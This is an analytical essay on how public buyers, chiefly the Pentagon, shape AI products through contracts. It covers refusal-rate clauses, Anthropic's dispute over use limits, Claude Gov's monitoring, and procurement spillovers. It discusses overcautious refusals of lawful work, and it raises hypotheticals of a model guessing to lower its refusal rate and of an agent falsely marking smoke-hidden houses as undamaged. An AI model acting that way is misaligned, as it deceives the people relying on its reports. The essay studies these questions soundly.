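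To be 95% confident that a model makes a dangerous mistake less than once in 1,000 tasks, evaluators need to test it on about 3,000 tasks without seeing one. The testing might take a day if a computer can grade the answers. But if a team of officers has to judge each answer and gets through 20 a day, it would finish 600 in the 30 days. Even if the team found no dangerous mistakes, evaluators could only be 95% confident that the rate is below about one in 200.

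Hegseth accepted this tradeoff openly, writing that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He told officials to remove "blockers" in testing and certification, and set up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not fixed by law. The case for speed is reasonable, since an old model may make mistakes that a newer one avoids. The 30 days start only at public release, so a developer that hands over its model a month before that doubles the time for testing. Anthropic briefed senior officials on its Mythos model before anyone outside the company could use it, which suggests that early contact is practical but doesn't show that early testing is.

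The objectivity criterion rules out models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, much as the civilian clauses originally did. Its effect depends on benchmarks that the strategy does not describe. It is unclear whether officials met the April deadline or have published any benchmarks since. Without benchmarks, developers have no clearer target than the civilian clauses give them.

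An "any lawful use" clause favors developers whose usage policies have few restrictions, or who are willing to waive them. A developer could accept the clause and deliver the same model as before, because waiving a usage policy changes what the customer has promised and leaves the model's refusals in place. The product changes only if the developer also trains the model to refuse less or removes the filters around it.

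In the strategy, Hegseth told officials to measure how much staff use each AI system and how much it helps their missions, and to base future funding mainly on the results. People tend to stop using a tool that keeps refusing their requests, so a developer would have a reason to reduce refusals even if its contract never mentioned them.

### What four developers signed

The best public evidence on the Pentagon's AI contracts comes from more than 400 pages that the news site The Intercept obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* reports that the Pentagon's four prototype agreements of July 2025 were with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The prototypes were for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting".

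Under all four agreements, the companies brief the department on how their models perform and what future ones may do. In return, the department can give them briefings on missions and threats "to inform development / release of technologies", along with datasets for benchmarking military uses. A company could therefore train towards a military benchmark that the public never sees, which would give these four an advantage over smaller rivals. The agreements also anticipate "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

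This is much more direct than anything in the civilian clauses, because the buyer can tell engineers what it needs while they are still working on the model. But the papers describe a plan for refinement and do not show what the engineers changed.

The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, called this a conflict of interest and said independent assessment would serve the public better. Her objection has some merit for a buyer too, because a vendor that forecasts a serious danger may lose a sale. But developers know the most about their unreleased models, so the department should still ask them.

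### The disputed phrase

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* quotes from an expanded version of OpenAI's agreement, numbered P00003. This version required OpenAI to test, evaluate and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed to the contents of P00003 that day.

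The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. It asked the government to confirm that this one was final, and a Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon said it was the signed and executed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had also contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

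Trevor Tiedeman, an assistant to the under secretary for research and engineering, then suggested the document might be a draft but said he was not sure what it was. He promised a full explanation but later stopped replying. Days afterwards, the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and the correct one would follow at some point. Finally, Pentagon spokesperson Jacob Bliss said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

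OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, issued a broader denial, saying that the company had never agreed to such language and that the department had proposed it in an earlier draft but removed it when OpenAI objected. Bliss's statement covers only active contracts, so unlike Evans's, it would be true even if an earlier, signed version had contained the phrase.

Neither side has given The Intercept the final text, which could settle the matter if published. OpenAI signed another version on 27 February to put its models on classified networks. That version still has a heading for the testing and refinement of Mission Models, but the government blacked out everything under it. By OpenAI's own account, the department asked for a model that rarely refuses, but it is not public whether OpenAI built one.

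### What a refusal rate counts

The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines to carry out:

refusal rate = requests declined / requests made

Evaluators measure refusals by putting a set of requests to the model, usually several times each because its answers vary. People or another model then label each answer as a refusal or not. Some answers are hard to label, since a model may answer only half of a question or give vague advice instead of the list the user wanted. XSTest, a public test from 2023, has a separate label for partial refusals. It also separates 250 safe requests from 200 unsafe ones, which helps evaluators distinguish mistaken refusals, such as not explaining how to "kill" a frozen computer program, from correct ones, such as not helping to kill a neighbour.

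The definition of Mission Models made no such distinction. In this invented example, a military office sends 1,000 requests to three models. The table shows how many each one refuses.

| Type of request | Number | Public model | Model tuned for military work | Model without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine office work | 900 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Lawful military analysis | 80 | 40 | 1 | 0 |
| Unlawful requests | 20 | 19 | 19 | 0 |
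| **Refusal rate, all requests** | | **6.4%** | **2.0%** | **0%** |
| **Refusal rate, lawful requests only** | | **4.6%** | **0.1%** | **0%** |

If the contract counts every request, the tuned model scores clearly worse than the model without safeguards, even though 19 of its 20 refusals are correct. A developer that wants a "minimal" rate would then have to remove the correct refusals too. If the contract counts only lawful requests, the two models score almost the same, and the developer would gain very little by removing the last safeguards.

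The overall rate also depends on the mix of requests. If the office sent 9,900 routine requests instead of 900, the public model's overall rate would fall from 6.4% to about 1.1% with no change to the model. The model would still refuse half of the requests for lawful military analysis, which is presumably the problem the Pentagon wants to solve.

Refusals can get in the way of lawful government work. The consumer version of ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise drone strikes, a request that a targeting officer could lawfully make. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some staff prompts. Anthropic and its partners worked with the government to fix this. Khlaaf told The Intercept that minimal refusal probably means "little or no safeguards", but a buyer could also use the phrase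 to request the kind of fix the CDC needed. The document does not specify which requests the department had in mind.

Counting only lawful requests is difficult. Tracking someone's phone may be legal with a warrant and illegal without one, and the model has only the words of the request to go on. If a contract penalises every refusal of a lawful request, the developer's safest course is to train the model to answer in both cases and leave the user to judge whether the request is lawful. The department may accept this, since soldiers and officials are already accountable for their actions. But training the model this way removes a check that might have caught an unlawful order.

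A low refusal rate also doesn't show whether the answers are any good. A model could lower its rate by guessing when it lacks the information to identify a building, but an officer would be much better off with a refusal. This is the multitasking problem again, and to avoid it the buyer would have to measure accuracy on the same requests.

### Anthropic keeps two restrictions

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was more about permitted uses than about refusals. Since March 2025 the military had used Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic made for national security customers. By January 2026 the usage policy for military work allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had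 no technical means of enforcing the limits.

In autumn 2025 the department was planning to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its platform for giving staff access to AI models. It told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. On surveillance, the company argued that AI enables things that existing law was not written to address.

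On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep out suppliers through which an adversary could sabotage military systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security.

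Anthropic still refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The formal designations followed in early March. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed one of them, his under secretary Emil Michael told Amodei "we are very close here" in an email about new contract language.

Anthropic's agreement with the department was worth at most $200 million over two years, but the company told the court that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. If developers sought only profit, a buyer with that much power over their other sales would usually get its way. Anthropic refused to drop the limits, saying that doing so would erode the purpose for which it was founded. It may also have expected some customers and staff to value the refusal, but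 outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered.

### Two designations, two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company had to sue in two courts, which reached opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. She struck down one designation and blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, but noted that the department was free to choose another AI vendor. In April, an appeals court had paused the government's appeal against an earlier, temporary order in the case, according to MLex's *US appeal of loss to Anthropic stayed by US Ninth Circuit* (2026).

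In Washington, an appeals panel upheld the other designation two to one on 25 September. The majority rejected the retaliation claim and found the designation reasonable, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's argument that the ruling leaves American firms open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed similar rulings three times since 2018. For now,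 the Pentagon can keep Claude out of military contracts, but civilian agencies can buy it.

The judges worried about different failures. The Washington majority wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. In California, the government did not dispute that Anthropic cannot access, alter or switch off a model once the military has it, but argued that the company might tamper with a future version. The government also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands.

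A model could still refuse in the middle of an operation without anyone altering it, so the majority's worry has some basis. But the department already tests each new Claude model before using it, and Lin found nothing in its records to explain why those tests would miss such a problem. Measuring the refusal rate on realistic missions addresses the risk of a sudden refusal. An "any lawful use" clause doesn't, because it changes what the military may ask without changing how the model responds.

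### What the other three accepted

OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to put their models on classified networks soon after Anthropic's talks collapsed. OpenAI signed on 27 February, the day of Hegseth's deadline, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the deal "definitely rushed".

| Company | Known limits on military use | Known military version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | Claude Gov |
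| OpenAI | By its own account, no mass domestic surveillance, directing of autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions | "Mission Models", named in contract papers |
| Google | Classified-network papers not released by September 2026 | None named in the reported papers |
| xAI | Classified-network papers not released by September 2026 | None named in the reported papers |

OpenAI's stated limits look at least as strict as the ones Anthropic lost its contract over, but The Intercept reads the agreement as allowing any use the government considers legal. Both descriptions could be accurate if the contract prohibits surveillance and autonomous weapons only where existing law or policy already does. The public cannot check this because the government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section. The documents it has released on Google and xAI have no such section, but they cover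 the earlier prototype work.

Less is known about xAI's terms than about its role. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that by January 2026 the Pentagon was already planning to use xAI's model, Grok, across classified and unclassified networks. That was more than a month before the break with Anthropic, so Hegseth had good reason to say he had other vendors.

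Claude Gov is the clearest example of how a military variant differs from a commercial model. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov only records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the scoring system cannot affect the model's behaviour. Anthropic made these models for national security users, and they probably would not exist without that demand. This is good evidence that a government customer can change a product, but not that the January strategy did, because Claude Gov was already in use ten months before it. Anthropic was also the only developer to reject the strategy's main contract term.

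The other companies had also relaxed their public policies before the strategy. OpenAI dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses in 2024, and Google abandoned a similar pledge on weapons and surveillance in 2025. The prospect of defence contracts may well have influenced both decisions. If so, the Pentagon's spending had already brought about much of the change before Hegseth wrote any criteria.

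### Who should set the limits

Hegseth's central argument is that the president and the American people should decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the department on more practical grounds, arguing that a military which depends on a vendor's AI faces uncertainty if the vendor keeps control over lawful uses. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits. If that is what they meant, the objection is strong, because a commander under attack can't wait for a company to grant an exception.

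Anthropic replied that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and it offered to help move the work to another vendor. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. A developer's refusal to sell its product for a particular purpose falls short of a veto when competitors will sell theirs. The refusal would be much closer to a veto if only that developer had a capability the military needed, or if all the leading developers refused together.

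Some of the Pentagon's critics share part of its worry. Khlaaf thinks private corporations should not make decisions about warfare that are the state's responsibility, including which safeguards a military model should have. But she wants tighter public control over these systems, whereas Hegseth wants vendors to impose fewer restrictions.

Contracts are a poor way to settle permitted uses and refusals. They bind only the parties, who can rewrite them at any time. Each vendor may also get different terms, so the same surveillance task could breach one company's contract and comply with another's. The public often cannot read the terms. The Intercept went to court to get OpenAI's agreement and still could not establish what the agreement required on refusals.

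An "any lawful use" clause has a similar weakness. It leaves every limit to existing statutes and military policy, so it works well only if they already address what AI can do. If Anthropic is right that surveillance law does not, the clause settles a question that Congress has not considered. A statute could set one rule for all vendors and would outlast any contract. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that by July 2026 a defence bill contained a narrower provision, which would stop the Pentagon from designating an American company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms. That would protect a vendor's right to refuse, but it would not decide what the military may do with models it buys from other vendors.

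## When one buyer's terms reach a firm's other products

Anthropic tuned Claude Gov for national security customers and kept selling a more restricted Claude to everyone else, so the changes apparently stayed in the government's product. Sometimes a change made for one buyer carries over into products sold to others, which economists call a spillover. If spillovers are common, a public buyer can influence AI that it never buys. The strongest evidence of spillovers among AI firms comes from police contracts in China.

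### Police video and shop software

A Chinese police department that buys face recognition typically gives the vendor access to its surveillance video. In one 2018 contract, a city police force in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. The vendor can train an algorithm on this kind of data and then adapt the algorithm for other uses, such as tracking shoppers in a store. But police work takes up engineers who could have been making commercial products. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, tested which effect is larger.

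They identified 7,837 Chinese firms that make face recognition software and matched them to almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They could not see how much video each firm received, so they counted the high-resolution cameras that local agencies had already bought. They classed a police contract as data-rich if it came from a prefecture (a region below the province) with more cameras per person than the median, and data-scarce if it came from one with fewer. They measured output using China's compulsory register of software releases, and trained a machine-learning model to sort the products by intended customer.

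For each six-month period around a firm's first police contract, their model is, in simplified form,

products released so far = firm effect + period effect + β₂ + β₁·D

D is 1 if the contract was data-rich and 0 if it was data-scarce. The firm effect removes lasting differences between firms, and the period effect removes industry-wide changes, such as those from national AI policies. Once these effects are removed, β₂ is the rise after a data-scarce contract, and β₁ is the extra rise after a data-rich one. The design is called triple-differences because it compares the periods before and after a contract, firms that won contracts at different times, and the two kinds of contract.

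| Time since first police contract | Rise in commercial products, data-scarce | Extra if data-rich | Rise in government products, data-scarce | Extra if data-rich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 years | 4.0 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 years | 5.8 | 1.9 | 5.6 | 2.9 |

After three years, a data-rich contract had led to about 1.9 more commercial products than a data-scarce one (95% confidence interval about 0.8 to 2.9), an increase of 20% on the level before the contract. These firms also made more government software, so the extra work for the police did not displace their commercial work. Beraja and colleagues contrast this with the wartime makers of artificial limbs, who specialised in what the government was buying.

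### Objections to the Chinese result

The two groups of firms differed from the start. Those with data-rich contracts were older, had more capital ($35 million on average, compared with $20 million) and had already released more software. The firm effect accounts for such differences if they stay constant, but firms whose output was already growing faster might also have been more likely to win data-rich contracts. Beraja and colleagues found no sign of this, since the two groups' output followed similar trends in the two years before the contract. The result also held when they left out Beijing and Shanghai, contracts in a firm's home province, or minor software updates.

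In *Discussion of Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021)*, a comment on an earlier draft, Bombardini (2021) raised a possibility that is harder to rule out. Police forces with many cameras may be better at choosing firms that are about to grow. The published study controls for a firm's age, capital, funding rounds and past output, but an official who has watched a demonstration may know things about a firm that are not in those records.

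The use of cameras per person to measure data also puzzled Bombardini. Suppose Harbin, with 10.6 million people, had 100,000 cameras and Daqing, with 2.9 million, had 50,000. Daqing would count as richer in data, although Harbin's cameras would probably record far more faces. Beraja and colleagues chose this measure because algorithms learn from seeing the same face repeatedly, and they got similar results using the total number of cameras.

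It is also odd that the extra commercial products appeared about as soon as the extra government ones, since a firm would probably need some time to turn police software into software for shops. And a count of releases does not measure whether any product became more accurate. The direction of the effect is fairly convincing, but the 20% figure is less so.

### What the police supplied

Firms in both groups had police customers, who presumably wanted broadly similar things from face recognition. Beraja and colleagues' comparison therefore removed the effect of those shared requirements and isolated the effect of having more video. The estimate barely changed when they controlled for the value of each contract, local incomes and a rough measure of how the contract's wording differed from that of non-police contracts. Their study is evidence that the benefits of data spill over to a firm's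 other products. It provides almost no evidence that a buyer's metric has this effect on its own, so an agency that demands 95% accuracy but supplies no data should not expect the same result.

Firms seem to have known what the video was worth, because more of them bid for data-rich contracts and they offered lower prices. They also later produced more software for storing and moving data, so some of the benefit may have come from learning to handle large datasets. But the main estimate hardly changed when Beraja and colleagues controlled for firms' earlier work on such software. Firms probably gained mostly by reusing the video or the algorithms they had trained on it. A law against sharing the video would not necessarily stop firms from reusing the algorithms.

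A test set can have a similar effect on a smaller scale. If a buyer shows a developer the cases that the developer's model got wrong, engineers can look for the cause and may fix it for every customer. The Pentagon's agreements with the four leading developers provide for datasets to benchmark military uses, which could have this effect. NIST keeps its test photographs hidden, so face recognition companies have much less information for finding the causes of errors.

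A buyer with enough examples can give developers some to learn from and keep the rest secret for scoring. The contract also has to specify whether the vendor may keep what it builds with the buyer's data. If the vendor must delete the trained model when the contract ends, other customers will get little benefit from that model.

### How much of the revenue is at stake

A buyer with no data to offer has to rely largely on its money. OpenAI's June 2025 agreement with the Pentagon had a ceiling of $200 million, but Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the department committed just under $2 million at signing and expected the work to finish in July 2026. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI wins $200M US Defence Pentagon deal* (2025) put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $10 billion at the time. Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026)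 put it at roughly $50 billion by the end of November 2026.

The table compares OpenAI with two invented vendors. One is a drone maker that wins the Pentagon's first-place order for 8,000 long-range drones at $4,500 each and has $24 million in other sales. The other is a software start-up with $3 million in other sales and one $1 million state contract, which is about the median value of a state AI contract according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026).

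| Vendor | Government's payment in a year | Vendor's total revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2025, amount committed at signing | $2 million | $10 billion | 0.02% |
| OpenAI, June 2025, full ceiling over two years | $100 million | $10 billion | 1% |
| OpenAI, June 2025, full ceiling in one year | $200 million | $10 billion | 2% |
| OpenAI, November 2026, full ceiling over two years | $100 million | $50 billion | 0.2% |
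| OpenAI, November 2026, full ceiling in one year | $200 million | $50 billion | 0.4% |
| Invented start-up with one state contract | $1 million | $4 million | 25% |
| Invented drone maker | $36 million | $60 million | 60% |

The original agreement was due to end in July, so the November rows show what a similar one would be worth to OpenAI now. The two-year rows use the length of Anthropic's agreement, which had the same ceiling. All the OpenAI figures are rough, because annualised revenue is an informal measure that extrapolates a full year from a shorter period. OpenAI would not tell Forlini how it calculates its own.

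Even so, a large public buyer matters far less to OpenAI than to the small vendors. A buyer with 1% of the market had little effect in the worked model, but the drone maker would probably redesign its product if the Pentagon asked. At OpenAI, $200 million would cover less than two days of cash burn, which the company reportedly expects to total $45 billion this year.

Current revenue understates a buyer's influence if the developer expects much larger orders later. OpenAI described its June 2025 agreement with the Pentagon as the first partnership in a new government business, so it was clearly hoping for more. It also said at the time that every use had to comply with its usage policies. By February 2026 it had signed an agreement for classified networks that The Intercept reads as allowing any use the government considers legal. OpenAI's revenue had almost certainly grown by then, making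 the original contract less important to its finances, yet the Pentagon seems to have gained influence over OpenAI's terms.

### Insurers and states that copy

A buyer's influence also grows when others adopt its terms. Medicare is the best-measured example. Until 1997 it paid surgeons about 15.5% more than other doctors for services it estimated to need the same resources. It merged the two rates in 1998, after other doctors complained. The average fee for one type of heart bypass fell from $1,428 to $1,283, while the fee for a common heart scan rose from $475 to $513.

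*In the Shadow of a Giant* (Clemens and Gottlieb, 2017) examines how private insurers' payments for about 2,200 services responded to a change in Medicare's fees. The change came from a political dispute among doctors, so it is unlikely to reflect new technology or a shift in demand, either of which might have moved private prices anyway. For every $1.00 that Medicare's fee rose or fell, private fees moved by $1.16 in the same direction (95% confidence interval roughly $0.74 to $1.57). Private insurers paid about 45% more than Medicare to begin with, so a fully proportional response would have been $1.45. A separate reform of Medicare's regional price adjustments gave a similar but less precise estimate of $1.12.

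Private insurers base their prices on Medicare's partly because a fee schedule covers thousands of services, and it is much easier for an insurer and a small practice to agree on a multiple of Medicare's prices than to negotiate each one. Clemens, Gottlieb and Molnár found in *Do Health Insurers Innovate?* (2017) that the largest insurer in Texas linked about three-quarters of its services, and 55% of its spending, to Medicare's relative prices.

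Clemens argues in a piece for the London School of Economics that this copying magnifies Medicare's effect on the development of medical technology. That is plausible, but the argument may apply less well to algorithms. The $1.16 figure is for services that private insurers already covered. For new devices, Clemens and Gottlieb cite a 2015 study in which only about half of insurers adopted Medicare's coverage policies and the rest wrote their own.

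The Texas insurer also departed from Medicare's scale for about 45% of imaging services but only 15% of office visits and similar consultations. It tended to pay less than the scale implied for services that depend on expensive equipment, where Medicare's price covers the average cost but one more scan costs much less. The gap between average cost and the cost of one more use is especially large for software, so private insurers may follow Medicare less closely when pricing AI than when pricing doctors' time.

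State and local governments copy each other's contracts more directly. In cooperative purchasing, one state runs a competition and negotiates the contract, and other governments can then adopt it without repeating the process. A vendor can therefore face a demand from the first contract from dozens of customers at once. There are currently few such demands to copy. The Federation of American Scientists classified 77% of the provisions in California, Florida and Utah's AI contracts as boilerplate, while 5.3% dealt with transparency and 2.4% with fairness and accountability.

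### Threats to a vendor's other sales

As in the worked model, a small buyer can get its way by putting a developer's other sales at risk. For OpenAI, 5% of sales would be about $2.5 billion a year, more than 12 times the full ceiling of its 2025 agreement. Selling the Pentagon a separate model variant offers little protection, because a military contractor barred from dealing with a developer has to give up the developer's ordinary commercial product as well.

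The threat can still fail, as it did with Anthropic. A buyer that carries it out no longer has a contract through which to ask for changes. It may still influence other developers, who have seen what can happen to a firm that refuses. Their later concessions are weak evidence of this influence, though, because those developers may have wanted the contracts anyway.

A narrower exclusion rule probably does more to change products. Under the Pentagon's ban on Chinese components, drone makers knew exactly which parts to replace, and Skycutter and SkyFall replaced them. A vendor facing a vague rule has to guess what would satisfy the buyer, and may decide not to pay for a redesign that could still be rejected.

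### When a separate version is cheaper

Large developers already make products only for government. Quartz's *OpenAI just got a $200 million U.S. defense contract* mentions ChatGPT Gov, a version for federal employees. The Washington Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI's government business would offer custom models for national security.

Whether a firm makes a variant for the government depends on how much business it would lose by making the same change for everyone. Suppose a variant costs $20 million a year to tune, test and run, while changing the ordinary product would drive away 0.1% of the developer's other revenue. A developer with $10 billion in other revenue would lose $10 million, so changing the product for everyone would be cheaper, but one with $50 billion would lose $50 million and save money by making the variant. As a developer grows, it therefore becomes more likely to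 meet a public buyer's requests in a version that nobody else uses.

Developers can adjust refusals, filters and standing instructions for one buyer late in development, at fairly low cost. But an ability that a model acquires in its main training run, such as reading aerial photographs well, is likely to end up in every version, because few customers bring in enough revenue to justify a second training run. A buyer that pays for better image analysis therefore probably has more effect on the public model than one that pays for fewer refusals.

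Separate products can also share underlying components, such as data. The Chinese firms sold different software to police and to shops, but the police video still seems to have helped with both. A government variant blocks spillovers mainly when the government's change is only in the tuning, or when secrecy rules stop engineers from taking anything back to the commercial model.

### Sellers who can refuse

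Clemens and Gottlieb found that Medicare influenced private prices most in areas where doctors belonged to many small, competing practices. In the one-third of markets dominated by a few large groups, private prices did not respond to Medicare's. This pattern held when they controlled for many other differences between markets. They attribute it to bargaining power, since a practice that an insurer cannot do without has less need to accept a price based on Medicare's.

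An AI developer with no close rival could resist a public buyer in the same way, but the leading developers now compete hard. Forlini reports that Google's latest model is taking market share and that Amazon has just released its first open model. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon had three other developers to turn to. But competition among developers helps a buyer much less once its daily work depends on one company's software.

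Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities between December 2023 and June 2024 for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, and they heard about this problem repeatedly. Vendors had added AI features to office software that the cities already used, and staff in several cities struggled to turn the features off. Some vendors would not let a city keep its data out of their AI training. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker, but it is harder for a city to drop software that all its departments rely on.

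These cities may have been giving vendors the kind of data that made the Chinese contracts valuable, and getting nothing in return. A police force in Heilongjiang could use its video to attract lower bids, but a city that accepts a vendor's standard terms may hand over its data without anyone having considered what it is worth.

### Buying without a contest

Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI reaches these cities without a full competition. Employees can buy cheap software with a government purchasing card, sign up for a free service, accept a donation or "piggyback" on another government's contract. One city's generative AI pilot cost $5. In these cases the city usually writes no specification and scores no rival offers, so the vendor doesn't learn what the city would have asked for. The city also often accepts the vendor's terms unchanged.

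We can't tell from the interviews what share of purchases or spending takes these routes. The researchers recruited participants through personal contacts, over-represented large cities, and did not interview vendors. But the mechanism does not depend on the share. Cost thresholds are based on the assumption that low-cost purchases carry little risk, which makes more sense for pencils than for software that might record residents' private conversations.

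Even a formal purchase did not guarantee a city much influence. Vendors often refused to supply accuracy figures for different demographic groups, or claimed that basic facts about their models were trade secrets. When they did supply performance figures, city staff did not always know how to judge them. A privacy manager in a large city, given the pseudonym Jennifer, asked how anyone could tell whether a reported score was good. Vendors also tested their products on their own data, which made it hard for cities to compare products.

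Reviewers were better able to enforce a city's standards when they had the authority to block a purchase. Rebecca, another participant, worked for a city that required an AI review before any purchase, and she turned down a product when the vendor told her that basic performance information was proprietary. Reviewers elsewhere could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

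Some cities have tried to gain influence by asking vendors for the same things. The GovAI Coalition, a network of local governments, publishes a standard fact sheet for vendors to complete and a contract addendum that covers incidents and audits. If hundreds of cities insisted on both, a vendor would have a reason to prepare the answers once and perhaps to run any tests it hadn't yet done. But most of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied planned to use only the items that mattered most to them, so a vendor would still face a different list in each city.

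## Writing safety into specifications, tests and payments

A city that cannot get basic accuracy figures from a vendor has little chance of getting a safer product. The US federal government is a much bigger customer, and it has tried to buy safer products at least three times: cars in the 1960s, cars with airbags in the 1980s and software in the 2020s. Both car purchases affected what the public could buy. The software rule lasted only about three years, and it is much less clear that it had the same effect.

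### Steering columns and airbags

Under *Public Law 88-515* (1964), the US government could buy passenger vehicles for its own use only if they had the safety devices that the head of GSA required. GSA published its list in 1965 for 1967 models. The list included dual brakes, padded dashboards and steering columns that collapse in a crash instead of spearing the driver.

When the 1967 models went on show, Time reported that dual brakes, collapsible steering columns, four-way flashers and extra padding were standard on almost all of them. Designing two steering columns, one for government sedans and one for other cars, would probably have cost a carmaker more than fitting the safer one to every car.

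Time's explanation was that carmakers wanted to get ahead of a new law. In September 1966, after Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* and Senate hearings, Congress had made safety standards compulsory for new cars from the 1968 models on. But cars take years to design, so engineers must have started on the 1967 steering columns before the law passed, when GSA's list was the most definite target they had. The purchasing rule probably deserves some of the credit, although fear of regulation might have produced similar cars. The law also required officials to base their first standards on existing ones, and GSA's were ready to use, so the government's purchasing requirements could quickly become requirements for all new cars.

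The airbag purchase was smaller and is easier to trace. In the early 1980s GSA and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked for 5,000 cars with driver airbags. General Motors opposed the specification and only Ford bid. GAO's *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984) put the extra cost, which NHTSA paid, at about $1,050 per car, or some $5 million total. In *Delivery of Ford Airbag Cars* (1985), Transportation Secretary Dole said she hoped the purchase would encourage manufacturers to offer airbags "to anyone who wants to buy" one.

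Ford did start selling driver airbags more widely. According to *Supplemental Driver Airbag System*, Ford offered the airbag to commercial fleets on the Tempo and Topaz, using key parts from a 1981 experimental programme. Driver's *Saving Face* (1986), an article in a US Air Force safety magazine, describes it as an option on both models. Ford had most of the technology in 1981 but put it into production for the government's order, which is good evidence that a purchase changed a product.

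The purchase did much less to put airbags in every car. In July 1984 Dole ordered carmakers to fit driver airbags or automatic seat belts by 1989, according to Automotive Fleet's *An Estimated 15,000 Saved by Airbags in Last 20 Years* (2004). Automotive Fleet's *Chrysler Introduces Driver-Side Air Bags* (1988) reports that Chrysler was making driver airbags standard on six car lines, shortly before the deadline. The regulation explains Chrysler's decision far better than the government's purchase of a few thousand Tempos does.

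The fleet of government cars was large enough to show that airbags worked reliably on ordinary roads, though GAO had warned that it was too small to show how many injuries they prevent. Roberts (1989), in *Crash Experience of Government Sponsored Air Bag Vehicles Through March 31, 1989*, counted 167 crashes in which the airbags of government Tempos and converted police cars inflated. Fourteen people in those crashes had moderate or serious injuries, and nobody had worse. NHTSA knew of no airbag that had failed to inflate when it should have.

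### A signed form for software

In 2020 hackers hid malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, whose software many federal agencies used. OMB responded in September 2022 with memo M-22-18, which told agencies to use only software whose producer had attested to following certain secure development practices. The final attestation form, from March 2024, covered practices such as protecting the computers used to build software and checking for known flaws before release. The producer's chief executive or a delegate had to sign it.

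Few companies build a separate version of their software for the government, so any real improvement would have reached all their customers. But the form required a signature and no test results, and many large vendors already followed most of the practices. Nobody seems to have compared the number of flaws in these vendors' products before and after they signed, so the form is evidence only that the government asked for something, which is the weakest grade of evidence.

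President Biden tried to strengthen the system in January 2025 by ordering vendors to submit evidence that officials could check. President Trump removed that requirement in June 2025, and in January 2026 OMB withdrew the 2022 memo, saying the process was burdensome and unproven. Agencies may still ask for the form, but they no longer have to.

With cars, an inspector could look at a steering column, and NHTSA could count crashes. A buyer who wants safer AI also needs to ask for properties that somebody can observe without relying on the vendor's word.

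### What to measure in an AI agent

Suppose the Interior Department bureau from the wildfire example now wants an AI agent to do the whole job of collecting aerial photographs, classifying every house and filing the damage map within 48 hours. The agent could meet the deadline dishonestly, for instance by marking every house hidden by smoke as undamaged.

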